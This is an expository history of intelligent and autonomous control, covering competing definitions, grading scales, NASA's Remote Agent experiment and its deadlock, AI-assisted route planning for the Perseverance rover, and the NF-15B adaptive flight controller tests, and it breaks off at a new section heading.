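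Suppose the drone has to plan a route, accurate to one metre, across an area one kilometre square. A map with one-metre squares has 1,000,000 of them. The planner could instead begin with 100 squares, each 100 metres wide, and find that its best rough route crosses 10. Dividing those into 10-metre squares gives 1,000. If the improved route crosses 100 of these, dividing them into one-metre squares gives another 10,000. The planner has then examined 11,100 squares, about 1 per cent of the number in the full map. But a 100-metre square that is mostly solid embankment can look blocked on the rough map even if there is a safe gap under one arch, and the planner will then never divide that square and find the gap.

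Meystel graded the results in four degrees. At the lowest, a system only corrects errors, as the thermostat does. At the second, it also plans, but uses only alternatives that the designer provided, as the bridge drone does. The drone would reach the third degree if it created its own alternative, such as landing on a pier to wait for the wind to drop. At the highest degree, a system reformulates its assignment when the situation changes. The drone would reach it if it found the bridge partly collapsed and began to look for survivors instead of photographing piers.

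This top degree goes beyond Saridis's definition, which left the choice of goal to a person. It is also hard to reconcile with Albus's view that a machine's ultimate goal comes from outside. Antsaklis, by contrast, wrote of systems with more autonomy in "achieving and even setting control goals". The members therefore disagreed about whether the person who sends the drone should still decide its purpose. An owner might welcome the search for survivors but object if the drone abandoned the piers to follow a passing boat, yet both decisions would get the same grade on Meystel's scale.

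Paul Werbos, of the US National Science Foundation, rejected the idea that thermostats count as intelligent. He wrote that true intelligent control "does not exist in any artificial system today". He reserved the term for a controller that combined the most important capabilities of the human brain. It would have to maximise some measure of success over time in an uncertain, nonlinear environment, and learn in real time on hardware organised like networks of neurons. Given enough hardware, it should also be able to learn symbolic reasoning as people do. He suggested calling lesser improvements "smart control" or even "brilliant control".

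Neither the thermostat nor the drone comes near this standard. Werbos therefore defined the field as the researchers who believe they have a clear plan for building such a controller. Some of them hoped to get there by making small improvements to existing controllers. Others compared this to trying to build an aeroplane by improving a car engine on the ground. His definition makes it harder to use "intelligent" as an advertising term, but it also makes intelligence largely irrelevant to replacing an operator. A machine might do every task in a bridge inspection well without being able to learn symbolic reasoning.

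### Autonomy as the aim

Antsaklis wanted to shift the argument from intelligence to autonomy. He argued that autonomy was what engineers wanted, and that methods people would call intelligent were one way to achieve it. On this view, a thermostat has a little autonomy and needs little or no intelligence. A drone has more autonomy, and whether its planner counts as intelligent is secondary.

Antsaklis illustrated how far there was to go with the "Houston control" problem, the space shuttle's dependence on a large staff of engineers on the ground. He thought it realistic in the near future to put some of their knowledge into onboard computers, so that the vehicle would rely less on ground stations and radio links. The easiest part of that knowledge to transfer is a list of faults and remedies, but Antsaklis was concerned with unanticipated events, which such a list would not cover.

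How autonomous the shuttle was depends on what one counts as part of the system. Antsaklis (2011), in *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, treats a car and its driver as one system, which can be fully autonomous in keeping to its lane at a steady speed. Without the driver, the car's control systems are only semi-autonomous. Likewise, the shuttle was highly autonomous together with Houston but much less so alone. Antsaklis still saw no general agreement about what constitutes intelligence, and compared the word "intelligent" to the "smart" in "smart phone".

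Nine years later he turned autonomy into something one could calculate. A system is autonomous, according to Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U if it can achieve all the goals in the presence of all the uncertainties without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy is

L = (measure of G) × (measure of U)

The formula does not account for how the system achieves its goals. An airport train on fixed rails and a car in city traffic may have the same goal of carrying passengers from one place to another, but the car needs far more autonomy because pedestrians and other drivers can do unexpected things.

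The result depends on the choice of measures. Suppose one drone can photograph 12 piers in winds of up to 5 metres a second, and another can photograph 6 piers in winds of up to 9. If wind speed measures the uncertainty, the first scores 12 × 5 = 60 and the second 6 × 9 = 54. But the force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed. If force is the measure, the first scores 12 × 25 = 300 and the second 6 × 81 = 486, so the second drone ranks higher. The formula is useful for stating what is being compared, but people still have to decide which uncertainties matter.

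Kevin Passino, of Ohio State University, also thought that performance and autonomy mattered more than the label. He described the general problem as constructing a controller C for a given plant P so that the specification T holds. Whether the design of C was inspired by a theory of the mind or a rule of thumb, "nothing magical is created". The result is a nonlinear controller, perhaps adaptive, and engineers can analyse it as such. Passino argued that anyone who can simulate a controller can also write down its equations.

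The thermostat is easy to analyse. If the room warms by 2 degrees an hour with the heating on and cools by 1 degree an hour with it off, the heating runs for one hour and rests for two, and the temperature stays between 19 and 21. The drone's planner is also a function, which turns a map, a position and a battery charge into a route. Engineers could in principle write that function down, but no calculation as short as the thermostat's will show that it produces a safe route on every map. Passino's argument establishes that engineers are entitled to ask for a proof, but not that they can give one.

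Passino also held that an intelligent controller should perform better, and with more autonomy, than the conventional one it replaces, and that the simplest solution that works is the best. By this standard, which is a sensible one for buyers, a drone would not need the planner if it could photograph as many piers in the same winds by flying a fixed route.

### The truss and its human manager

The report's most detailed example was the truss-assembly system at Rensselaer, which came from Saridis's own group and was meant for building NASA's planned space station, Freedom. Antsaklis reports that in a test, the group controlled the assembly of a truss at Rensselaer, in New York State, from NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. A telephone line was enough to link the sites because only commands travelled between them.

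The group finished designing a neural network to plan the task but never built it, and a human manager did the planning. Saridis nevertheless concluded in *Architectures for Intelligent Machines* that the system had "been successfully implemented", which was true only of the coordination and execution levels.

Lefebvre and Saridis (1992), from the same laboratory, are more precise in their report *Petri Net Controllers for Distributed Robotic Systems*. They state that the group had implemented the lower two levels. In their account, the execution level alone supports remote manipulation, adding the coordination level makes "supervised autonomy" possible, and full autonomy requires the organization level too. They thought that even modestly intelligent autonomous machines were "a number of years away".

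Under supervised autonomy, the operator gives commands directly to the dispatcher, the program that divides a command among the coordinators. She follows progress on a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and bars for actions. A token in a circle means the condition holds, and an action can begin only when all the circles leading into it contain tokens. For example, the arm can move only if the "valid path" circle contains a token.

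The operator could add and remove tokens with a mouse, and Lefebvre and Saridis describe arrangements that let her authorise a step, confirm it or take manual control. From circles that represented data, she could only remove tokens. She could stop the arm from using a path, but could not make it move by declaring a path that no program had calculated. The coordination level took over from her the job of checking preconditions, which included checking for her own mistakes, while she still decided what to build and in what order.

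By Saridis's definition, the machine did not yet replace a human mind in planning. Albus could still have called its lower levels intelligent, because they acted on sensor data. If the manager counted as part of the system, Antsaklis could have called the whole arrangement autonomous. All three descriptions fit the same test, so a reader cannot tell from the word "intelligent" who planned the truss assembly.

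### Grading what the designer does not know

At the end of the decade, Meystel and Messina still found no good formal measure of an intelligent controller or its performance, and in *The Challenge of Intelligent Systems* they blamed the field's mixture of disciplines. In a white paper for a NIST workshop, Meystel wrote that a buyer choosing between several intelligent systems needs a way to tell which will perform best in a particular application.

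In 2019 Wilson and colleagues, engineers at the University of Strathclyde, proposed a way of grading intelligent control systems. They started from another definition in the task force report, which describes such a system as one that can achieve a high-level goal by itself even though its designer could not completely define its goals, plant models and control laws. They derived three scales from this definition, each running from 0 to 4. A higher number means that the designer knew less in advance and left more to the controller.

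| Level | Environment | Controller | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete and exact model | Fixed and stable | Designer sets them all |
| 1 | Complete model, minor variations | Parameters vary in operation | Implied by a reward or cost to optimise |
| 2 | Changes during operation | Sensors or motors may fail in unknown ways | Specific goals change under a fixed overall goal |
| 3 | Physics poorly understood | Controller alters its own structure | Abstract, with no clear cost function |
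| 4 | No knowledge | No known structure | No knowledge |

The thermostat gets 1 for environment, 0 for controller and 0 for goals. Suppose the bridge drone flies in changing wind and sometimes carries an extra camera, which puts its environment at level 2. If it adjusts its gains in flight but does not check its sensor readings, its controller is at level 1. The owner has fixed the overall goal of photographing the piers, but the planner may change their order or drop one as the battery runs down, so the drone's goals are at level 2. Wilson and colleagues also gave grades of 2, 1 and 2 to WISDOM, a control system for rovers.

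The three grades vary independently. A neural network controller for a vehicle entering the atmosphere of Mars got 3 for environment, the highest environment grade in the survey, because the physics there is poorly known. It got 0 for goals because a person had already chosen its path. In terms of Saridis's definition, the controller replaces a pilot's skill under great uncertainty but doesn't take over any decision about where to go.

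Wilson and colleagues surveyed 42 applications. In 28 of them (two thirds), the designer had set all the goals. Another 10 had a reward or cost to optimise, and only 4 could change their specific goals during operation. No application reached level 3 for goals, which is a finding about the field. Level 4 is empty on all three scales because they defined it as a hypothetical maximum. They do not explain how they selected the 42 papers, so the proportions may not be typical, but the pattern agrees with the truss system, where people also still did the planning.

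No application reached level 3 for the controller either, because none changed the structure of its controller while operating. The great majority adjusted only the controller's parameters. Most of what engineers had published as intelligent control by 2019 was therefore a more flexible way to pursue goals that somebody else had chosen.

### Controllers that stop adapting

Wilson and colleagues also ruled out two kinds of controller that people often call intelligent. An adaptive controller doesn't count if the designer derived it by mathematical analysis alone, because it includes no artificial intelligence. A controller designed using artificial intelligence doesn't count if it stops updating its control scheme once in service, because, they argued, it cannot adjust to substantial uncertainty in its environment. *Classifying intelligence in machines* (Wilson, Marchetti and colleagues, 2020),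 a longer version of their work, again describes intelligent control as the field of control systems that can adapt to changes and learn to improve their actions.

Their argument holds for a frozen controller that meets something outside its training, but it is weaker when the training was broad. Suppose engineers train a drone in a simulator with parcels of up to 10 newtons and then freeze its controller. A second drone keeps adapting in flight but can cope only with parcels of up to 5 newtons. Only the frozen drone flies normally with an 8-newton parcel. If the range of parcels is the measure, Antsaklis's formula gives the frozen drone twice the autonomy for the same goals, and Albus would not object to calling it intelligent. The exclusion makes more sense as a rule about how a machine copes with change than as a measure of how much change it can cope with.

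The survey is less strict than the rule. In 3 of the 42 applications, the controller is at level 0, meaning its parameters are fixed. One of these searches for the best temperature for a fermentation process while it runs, so it adapts the choice of temperature but not the law that maintains it. By the same reasoning, a drone whose flight controller has fixed parameters but whose planner learns from each mission could still qualify, so one has to apply the exclusion to each function separately, as with Saridis's two conditions.

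The drone's buyer may prefer the frozen version anyway, because a controller that will not change after testing is easier to get approved. The buyer then has a reason to avoid the property that Wilson and colleagues require before they call a controller "intelligent".

### Goals in ordinary language

Wilson and colleagues illustrated level 3 for goals with instructions such as "explore this region and collect data". Part of the difficulty in 2019 was communicating such goals, since most controllers needed them as coordinates or formulas. Engineers have since connected large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to robots and drones, so a person can type such an instruction and receive a plan. This part of Saridis's forecast, that machines would respond to qualitative comments, has come true.

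A level 3 controller must decide which data are worth collecting, as well as accept an instruction written as a sentence. Take the instruction "photograph anything that looks wrong with the bridge". The software might translate it into a list of faults that its designer prepared, such as rust, missing bolts and cracks wider than two millimetres. The drone then has ordinary goals defined by the designer, however freely the operator phrased the instruction. Another design might use a trained model to score each picture for signs of damage and send the drone wherever the score is likely to be high. That scoring amounts to a cost function, which belongs at level 1, even if nobody can write the function down.

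A stronger case would be a drone that noticed a bird's nest blocking a drain, concluded that water would collect behind it and freeze, and went to look for damage there, although neither its designer nor the operator had mentioned drains. One could argue here too that the model's training had supplied an implicit standard of what matters. The boundary between levels 1 and 3 was clear enough when a designer wrote the cost function by hand, but it is much harder to draw when the standard comes from millions of documents the designer has never read.

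An engineer could follow Lemmon's advice to disturb the system by presenting the drone with defects that no one had listed, and with harmless oddities such as fresh paint or a shadow, and comparing its choices with those of experienced bridge inspectors. Following Passino, she should run the same trial with a drone that photographs every pier from fixed positions. If the inspectors find as many defects in those pictures, the ability to interpret the instruction has made the drone more convenient to use but has not improved the inspection.

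Excluding frozen controllers also makes some systems hard to classify. A language model on a drone may have fixed parameters but keep written notes, for instance that the wind curls around the third pier, which it reads before the next flight. Its behaviour changes with experience although its parameters do not. By Antsaklis's test of memory, this is learning control. Under the Strathclyde rule, the classification depends on whether the notes are part of the control scheme, a question that hardly arose when a controller's memory consisted of numbers.

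## First trials on real vehicles: planning in space and learning in flight, from 1999

Saridis's group never built the planning level of its truss-assembly machine, so a person did the planning. In May 1999 NASA had software do the planning on a real vehicle, the space probe Deep Space 1. Muscettola (2000), in *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth*, describes this planner as the first automatic one to operate in interplanetary space. Also in 1999, NASA and Boeing began flying neural networks on a modified F-15B fighter to find out whether a controller could learn in flight to cope with damage. Neither programme tested all of Saridis's definition, because the probe's software planned and made decisions but did not learn, and the fighter's pilot did all the planning.

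### Goals instead of commands

Operators normally control a probe by sending it a timed sequence of commands, which a large, skilled team prepares and checks against every known constraint. Remote Agent, the experimental software on Deep Space 1, received goals for a given period and worked out the commands on board. At 96 million kilometres, a signal takes 5 minutes 20 seconds each way. As with the Mars rovers, people on Earth had enough time to plan, so the case for an onboard planner rested mostly on Saridis's second condition, the cost of the people. The first condition applied at times, because the probe could not communicate with Earth while pointing its camera at asteroids.

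The software had four parts, according to the team's own account, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). A mission manager took the goals for the coming period from a long-range list and added a forecast of the probe's condition. A planner turned these into a timetable. An executive broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked the results. The fourth part, which included a diagnosis program called Livingstone, used a model of the spacecraft to infer each device's state and recommended a repair when a device had failed.

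The planner also had to leave out some tasks when time was short. The probe found its position by photographing asteroids, and it had to turn its whole body to aim the camera. If it had four hours for photographs and each turn and picture took an hour and a quarter, it could photograph only three asteroids. Given four, the planner would drop the one with the lowest priority. The team planned for such a choice in the experiment by listing more asteroids than the probe had time to photograph.

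When something failed, the software tried simple remedies first. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, gives the example of a camera that does not respond. The executive turns it off and on again. If that does not help, it requests a new plan from the planner that still achieves the goals. If the problem is too serious, the software stops and waits for help from Earth. People therefore still handled the problems that the models did not cover, the ones Antsaklis had in mind when he wrote about the engineers in Houston.

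### Who approved the plans

The team had to show that plans nobody had seen in advance would be safe. It could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test rigs, because the rig ran no faster than real time and other teams needed it. The team ran most tests on simpler simulators, including about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting conditions, and found more than 800 bugs in six months.

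Some assumptions still turned out to be wrong. The planner's tests had allowed at most 20 minutes for a turn, but real turns could take over an hour, and in a tight schedule the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. The engineers identified 25 times when the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 plans that started at, near or between them. They found two more bugs, estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of all possible start times, and wrote a procedure for that case too.

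Besides testing Remote Agent, NASA made sure that a single command, from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection, would disable it completely. Engineers responsible for the probe's subsystems also reviewed the commands Remote Agent had issued in rehearsals. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space 1 ruled out switching off the camera, because they were worried about its temperature, and limited the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The team cut the experiment from six days to two. Within these limits, the software carried out the plans it made on board without sending them to Earth for approval.

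### A deadlock after twenty hours

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. California time on 17 May. The planner soon caused some alarm by searching for its first plan in a different order from the one the engineers had seen in rehearsals. They later found that the file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the version on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. The team then simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. Remote Agent detected that it could not turn the camera off, abandoned its plan and made a new one that left the camera on.

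At about seven the next morning, the ion engine was still running after the executive should have shut it down. The part of the software that issues commands had stopped while other parts kept working, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of a JPL statement. Two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other.

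The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that only one thread may run at a time. Such an omission can leave two threads waiting for each other forever. Thread A checks for a message from thread B, finds none, and prepares to sleep until one arrives. If B sends its message just before A falls asleep, A misses it, and B waits for a reply that never comes. In nearly every run, the message arrives slightly earlier or later and nothing goes wrong.

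The threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 races has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in 3,000 trials, yet it is more likely than not to appear over 700 races in service. Livingstone did not help, because its model covered the spacecraft and the failure was in the executive. The people reading the telemetry noticed the problem.

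The engineers used simple commands to get more information from the executive, then stopped the experiment, which had achieved about 70 per cent of its objectives. By late afternoon they had found the cause, and they quickly wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. The managers accepted the new experiment but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough. They considered a second deadlock very unlikely in so short a run, so on Friday 21 May the probe ran the same faulty code again.

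The managers had good reason to trust the software with new goals but not with a correction to a known fault. The new goals used code that had been tested for months, whereas even a small repair put the results of that testing in doubt. The team's own review board had followed the same policy before the flight, rejecting 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10.

Friday's run also had a minor fault. Supporting software failed to confirm a change in the state of the ion engine, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. From then on, its record of the spacecraft's state was inaccurate, but this did no harm.

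JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported that the experiment had succeeded, and it did meet the agreed objectives. These required the software to perform specific functions, such as replanning after a failure or rejecting a goal it could not achieve. They did not set how long it had to run without help, and the failures it had to diagnose were simulated. Remote Agent showed that a machine could plan for a real spacecraft, but it ran for only about 20 hours before people had to step in. NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on the satellite Earth Observing-1, again with simulated faults, as *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports.

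### Mars rovers and the drives of December 2025

On Mars, NASA routinely leaves a smaller decision to software. Planners on Earth still set waypoints for the Perseverance rover. Between them, according to NASA, software called AutoNav maps the ground ahead in three dimensions and steers around hazards while the rover is moving. NASA estimates that the rover crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time its predecessors would have taken.

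*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover drove 17.7 kilometres in its first Martian year and that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of that distance, or about 15.6 kilometres. The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, which the rover Opportunity took 14 years to reach. By 28 October 2024, Perseverance had driven about 90 per cent of its journey autonomously, compared with 6.2 per cent for the older rover Curiosity (Robotics Center, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026). These percentages measure distance and overstate how much the rover decides, because on open ground AutoNav may find no hazards and simply follow the line to the next waypoint, which people chose.

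On 8 and 10 December 2025 an AI model also took over part of the planners' work. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, for which the model, Claude, chose the waypoints. It used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. According to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by the model's developer, Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

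People approved both plans before sending them. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the routes. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL's announcement describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", which can be true only of the first draft. Even for that draft, the engineers had supplied the model with data and experience from years of driving.

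The reason to use the model instead of human planners was to save their time, which is Saridis's second condition. Distance was not a reason, because the model planned the routes before the commands left Earth. The engineers estimate that the method will halve route planning time, but two short drives are not enough to confirm this, and both accounts come from organisations with an interest in a good result. A useful trial would count the hours people spend checking routes as well as drawing them. It would also include ground where a bad route can end a mission, such as the sand trap that the rover Spirit drove into in 2009 and never left.

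### A fighter that carried its pilot

The Intelligent Flight Control System, a joint programme of NASA and Boeing, ran from 1999 to 2009 and tested whether a controller could learn in flight. It used an NF-15B, an F-15B with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. A pilot in the cockpit chose the manoeuvres and rated the results, so the flights could show whether a machine can relearn how to control a damaged aircraft, but not whether it can do without a pilot. NASA simulated the damage and limited the tests to part of the aircraft's normal range of flight conditions.

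In the first phase, the engineers wanted to measure damage before correcting for it. An aircraft's response depends on numbers called stability and control derivatives. One of them is how much the force that pitches the nose up or down changes with each degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If part of the tail breaks off, this number changes, and a controller designed for the old value will respond too weakly or too strongly. On the first flights, in 1999, networks trained beforehand estimated these derivatives. By 2003 a second kind of network was correcting the estimates during flight.

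Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022) point out in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* that the controller never used the corrected estimates on the real aircraft. Engineers had connected the network to the controller only in simulation. What the network learned did not change how the aircraft flew, so Emami and colleagues do not count the system as truly adaptive.

### The control law of the second phase

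For the second phase, which flew from 2006, the engineers gave up measuring the damage and let a network respond directly to errors. They started from a simplified model of the aircraft, which Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, write as

x' = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state of the aircraft, such as its rates of pitch and roll, and u is the set of deflections of its control surfaces. The matrix A describes how the present motion affects the acceleration, and B describes how much acceleration each surface produces. To obtain a commanded acceleration x'_c, the controller solves the equation for u:

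u = B⁻¹(x'_c − Ax)

Engineers call this dynamic inversion. It would be enough by itself if A and B were exact. Because they are not, and damage makes them worse, the command has three parts:

x'_c = x'_ref + U_dd − U_ad

The first part, x'_ref, is the acceleration of an ideal aircraft when the pilot moves the stick in the same way. The second is ordinary feedback,

U_dd = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d e'

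where e is the difference between the ideal rotation rate and the measured one, and the three values of K are fixed gains. The third part comes from the network:

U_ad = WᵀB_a

B_a is a list of inputs, such as the pitch command and the angle of attack, and W is a list of weights, one for each input. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The weights change according to the learning rule

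W' = −G(Z B_a + L|Z|W)

in which Z is a learning signal calculated from the error e, G is the learning rate, and L is a damping constant that restrains the growth of the weights.

The main test for this law was a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. Suppose one degree of deflection normally produces a pitch acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared, and leave out Ax and the feedback. For a command of 10, the inversion gives 10/2 = 5 degrees. When the left stabilator jams, half the effect is lost, so 5 degrees produce an acceleration of only 5. If the weight on the pitch command changes from 0 to −1, then U_ad = −10 and x'_c = 20. The inversion then gives 10 degrees, and the aircraft accelerates at 10 as the pilot intended, although the network receives no information about which part failed.

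In flight, the engineers limited this weight to −0.5. In the example, that limit would produce an acceleration of 7.5 and leave the rest to ordinary feedback. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the weight generally reached its limit in formation flight, and thought a higher limit might have improved pitch control.

This may not have been learning control in Antsaklis's sense, which requires memory of past situations. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the network as software that stores the aircraft's measured responses and uses them to alter the control gains. But it stored them only as the current values of its weights, with no record of the circumstances. The designers had also left out products of different inputs, which would have let the network respond differently in different conditions. The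 F-15B was therefore closer to the drone that adjusts to a parcel but has to search again next time than to the drone that remembers the adjustment.

### Simulated structural damage

To imitate structural damage, the engineers changed how the canards moved. The canards normally turn with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft neutrally stable. The engineers multiplied this movement by a factor that was 1 in normal flight, and the more negative they made it, the less stable the aircraft became. Bosworth measured two safety margins in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The gain margin here is how far the strength of the feedback can fall before control becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much further the response can lag. Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the frequency at which he measured it gives roughly the extra delay the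 system could tolerate.

| Canard factor | Gain margin, network off / on (dB) | Phase margin, off / on (degrees) | Tolerable extra delay, off / on (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 / 6.3 | 47.3 / 47.1 | 0.24 / 0.21 |
| −1.00 | 3.1 / 6.5 | 41.3 / 47.3 | 0.24 / 0.20 |
| −1.25 | 2.5 / 4.6 | 27.6 / 41.3 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
| −1.50 | 1.7 / 5.0 | 17.4 / 46.3 | 0.15 / 0.21 |
| −1.75 | 0.6 / not flown | 12.4 / not flown | 0.12 / not flown |

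At a factor of −1.5, the feedback could lose only 18 per cent of its strength with the network off, but 44 per cent with it on. This is good evidence that the network helped. Tolerable delay improved less, and under mild damage it was slightly shorter with the network on. The network restored stability by strengthening the feedback, and a stronger, faster loop tolerates less delay.

The weights also failed to settle, especially under severe damage. At −1.5 the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The weights kept changing during the second run, and one reached its limit. The aircraft came closer to the ideal response, but the stronger feedback reduced its safety margin at high frequencies and might eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule did not include stability, so Bosworth warned that the network would react to a shrinking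 margin only once oscillations had begun.

### The jammed stabilator and the roll oscillation

Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the F-15B on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 are fully satisfactory. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. The ratings with a jammed stabilator are below, where "trim" means the stabilator's position in steady flight.

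| Position of the jammed stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot A's first two ratings are for the same failure on different days. By the second day, the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that he was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally, which changes how pitch and roll affect each other. Because he had adapted on his own, the network had less to improve than the engineers had expected.

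The network made the aircraft more responsive in pitch and, in one case, cut the unwanted roll from a pitch command by about 30 per cent. But Pilot B twice rated roll control a 7 and reported a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll commands into the control of pitch. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, as intended, but it distorted the roll response. In a computer model, changing a second weight from −0.15 to −0.5 removed the distortion. The network did not make this change in flight because of a dead zone, a threshold below which it ignored errors. The engineers had set the thresholds at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in simulated flights of an undamaged aircraft, so that the network would not react to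 trivial errors. The roll errors stayed below the threshold even while Pilot B could feel the aircraft rocking.

### How fast learning drives a surface to its limit

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found another fault in the system, this time in the choice of inputs. One input contained U_dd, the output of the ordinary feedback. U_dd and the learning signal Z come from the same error, so they usually have the same sign, and the weight kept growing in one direction. Signals also took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds to pass between the network and the flight computer. Whenever the pilot moved the stick, this delay produced an error that no weight could remove. The weight grew, the feedback became stronger and the aircraft began to oscillate. The oscillation increased the error, so the weight grew even faster,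 and this could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

A high learning rate G adds to the danger, but engineers have a reason to raise it because the pilot of a damaged aircraft needs help quickly. In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) call this aggressive learning and warn that it can saturate the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. A saturated actuator has reached its limit and cannot respond to a larger command.

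The jammed stabilator shows how this happens. In a simplified version without the damping term, the network corrects its weight once after each response by subtracting 0.01 × error × command. For a command of 10, the first deflection is 5 degrees and the error is 5, so the weight changes from 0 to −0.5 and the next deflection is 7.5 degrees. The next two corrections bring the deflection to 8.75 and then 9.4 degrees, close to the correct value of 10.

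Now the pilot pulls the stick twice as far and commands 20. The first deflection is 10 degrees, so the error is 10. The weight changes by 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 2, and the next deflection is 30 degrees instead of the correct 20. The error of −10 then returns the weight to 0. The stabilator swings between 10 and 30 degrees for as long as the command lasts. If it can move only 25 degrees, it hits its limit on every other step.

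Doubling the command has quadrupled the effect of each correction, from half the error to twice the error, because the command is part of the error and also multiplies it. The real network changed its weights in small steps, 80 times a second. But because of a delay of four or five steps, it made several corrections before the first took effect, so a high learning rate could cause the same kind of overshoot.

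Saturation also distorts the network's learning. If the surface is at its limit and the aircraft still turns too slowly, the error remains and the weight keeps growing. When the pilot reverses the stick, the controller applies the oversized weight to the new command.

### The redesign and its results

Burken and colleagues removed U_dd from the network's inputs, which ended the one-way growth but also slowed the learning. They needed a higher learning rate to compensate, and reduced it during large commands:

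Ĝ = G/(1 + B_aᵀRB_a)

R is a diagonal matrix of constants that sets how strongly each input reduces the learning rate. The example has one input. With R = 0.01, a command of 10 divides the learning rate by 2, and each correction removes 25 per cent of the error. A command of 20 divides the rate by 5, and each correction removes 40 per cent. No correction removes more than half the error, however large the command.

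The new design also simplified the dead zones. The earlier design had 23, one for each input to the network (6 for roll, 7 for pitch and 10 for yaw). Some let nearly all errors through while others on the same axis blocked nearly all of them, so the weights changed without coordination. The new design had one threshold per axis, such as 2 degrees per second for roll. For yaw, the network now learned from sideslip, the sideways angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of motion through the air.

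Finally, they made every weight shrink slightly at each step. A weight that keeps 99.9 per cent of its value at each step loses about 8 per cent in a second unless new errors restore it. This guards against weights growing out of control, but it also makes the network lose what it has learned.

The redesigned network performed better in flight than the earlier one. With the stabilator jammed at trim, the pilots rolled the aircraft from one side to the other, and the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without a network. The earlier network did no better, but the new one reduced the error to 7. For precise tracking in formation, the average rating was 4 without a network. It worsened to 5 with the earlier network and improved to 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues had already cautioned that a definitive rating would need more data. NASA had retired the aircraft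 three months before they presented their results in April 2009, so the programme could not collect any more.

### Why the programme ended in doubt

The 2022 review by Emami and colleagues reports two concerns that remained after the flights. The design was very complex, and its behaviour in unexpected failures was hard to predict. Both concerns mattered most for aircraft with people on board. As an example of the complexity, the engineers had to set the 23 thresholds in a simulator and then repeat the tests for a wide range of failures, because a value that suited one failure could be wrong for another.

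The controller was unpredictable because it learned in flight. Nearly identical damage led to an oscillation with one pilot but not the other, presumably in part because the network had learned from different stick movements. Unlike a frozen controller, this one also changed during a flight, so a successful test was only weak evidence of how it would behave after another series of manoeuvres.

Burken and colleagues noted in the slides presented with their results that research on adaptive control had declined once before, after the crash of the X-15, an experimental rocket plane. They also included "How can we certify a Neural Network?" in a list of questions that their talk did not fully answer. In 2009 NASA started a successor project, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, to look for simpler adaptive methods that engineers could verify to the standard required for safety-critical systems.

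## What happens to the operator who stays as supervisor: experiments of 2000–2014

On the space probe, the fighter and the Mars rovers, the machine took over part of the work, but people still watched it, corrected it or finished the job. Saridis's definition covers only operators whom the machine replaces. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied operators who stay as supervisors, often by giving people an automated task and then making the automation fail.

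### Ten ways to share a decision

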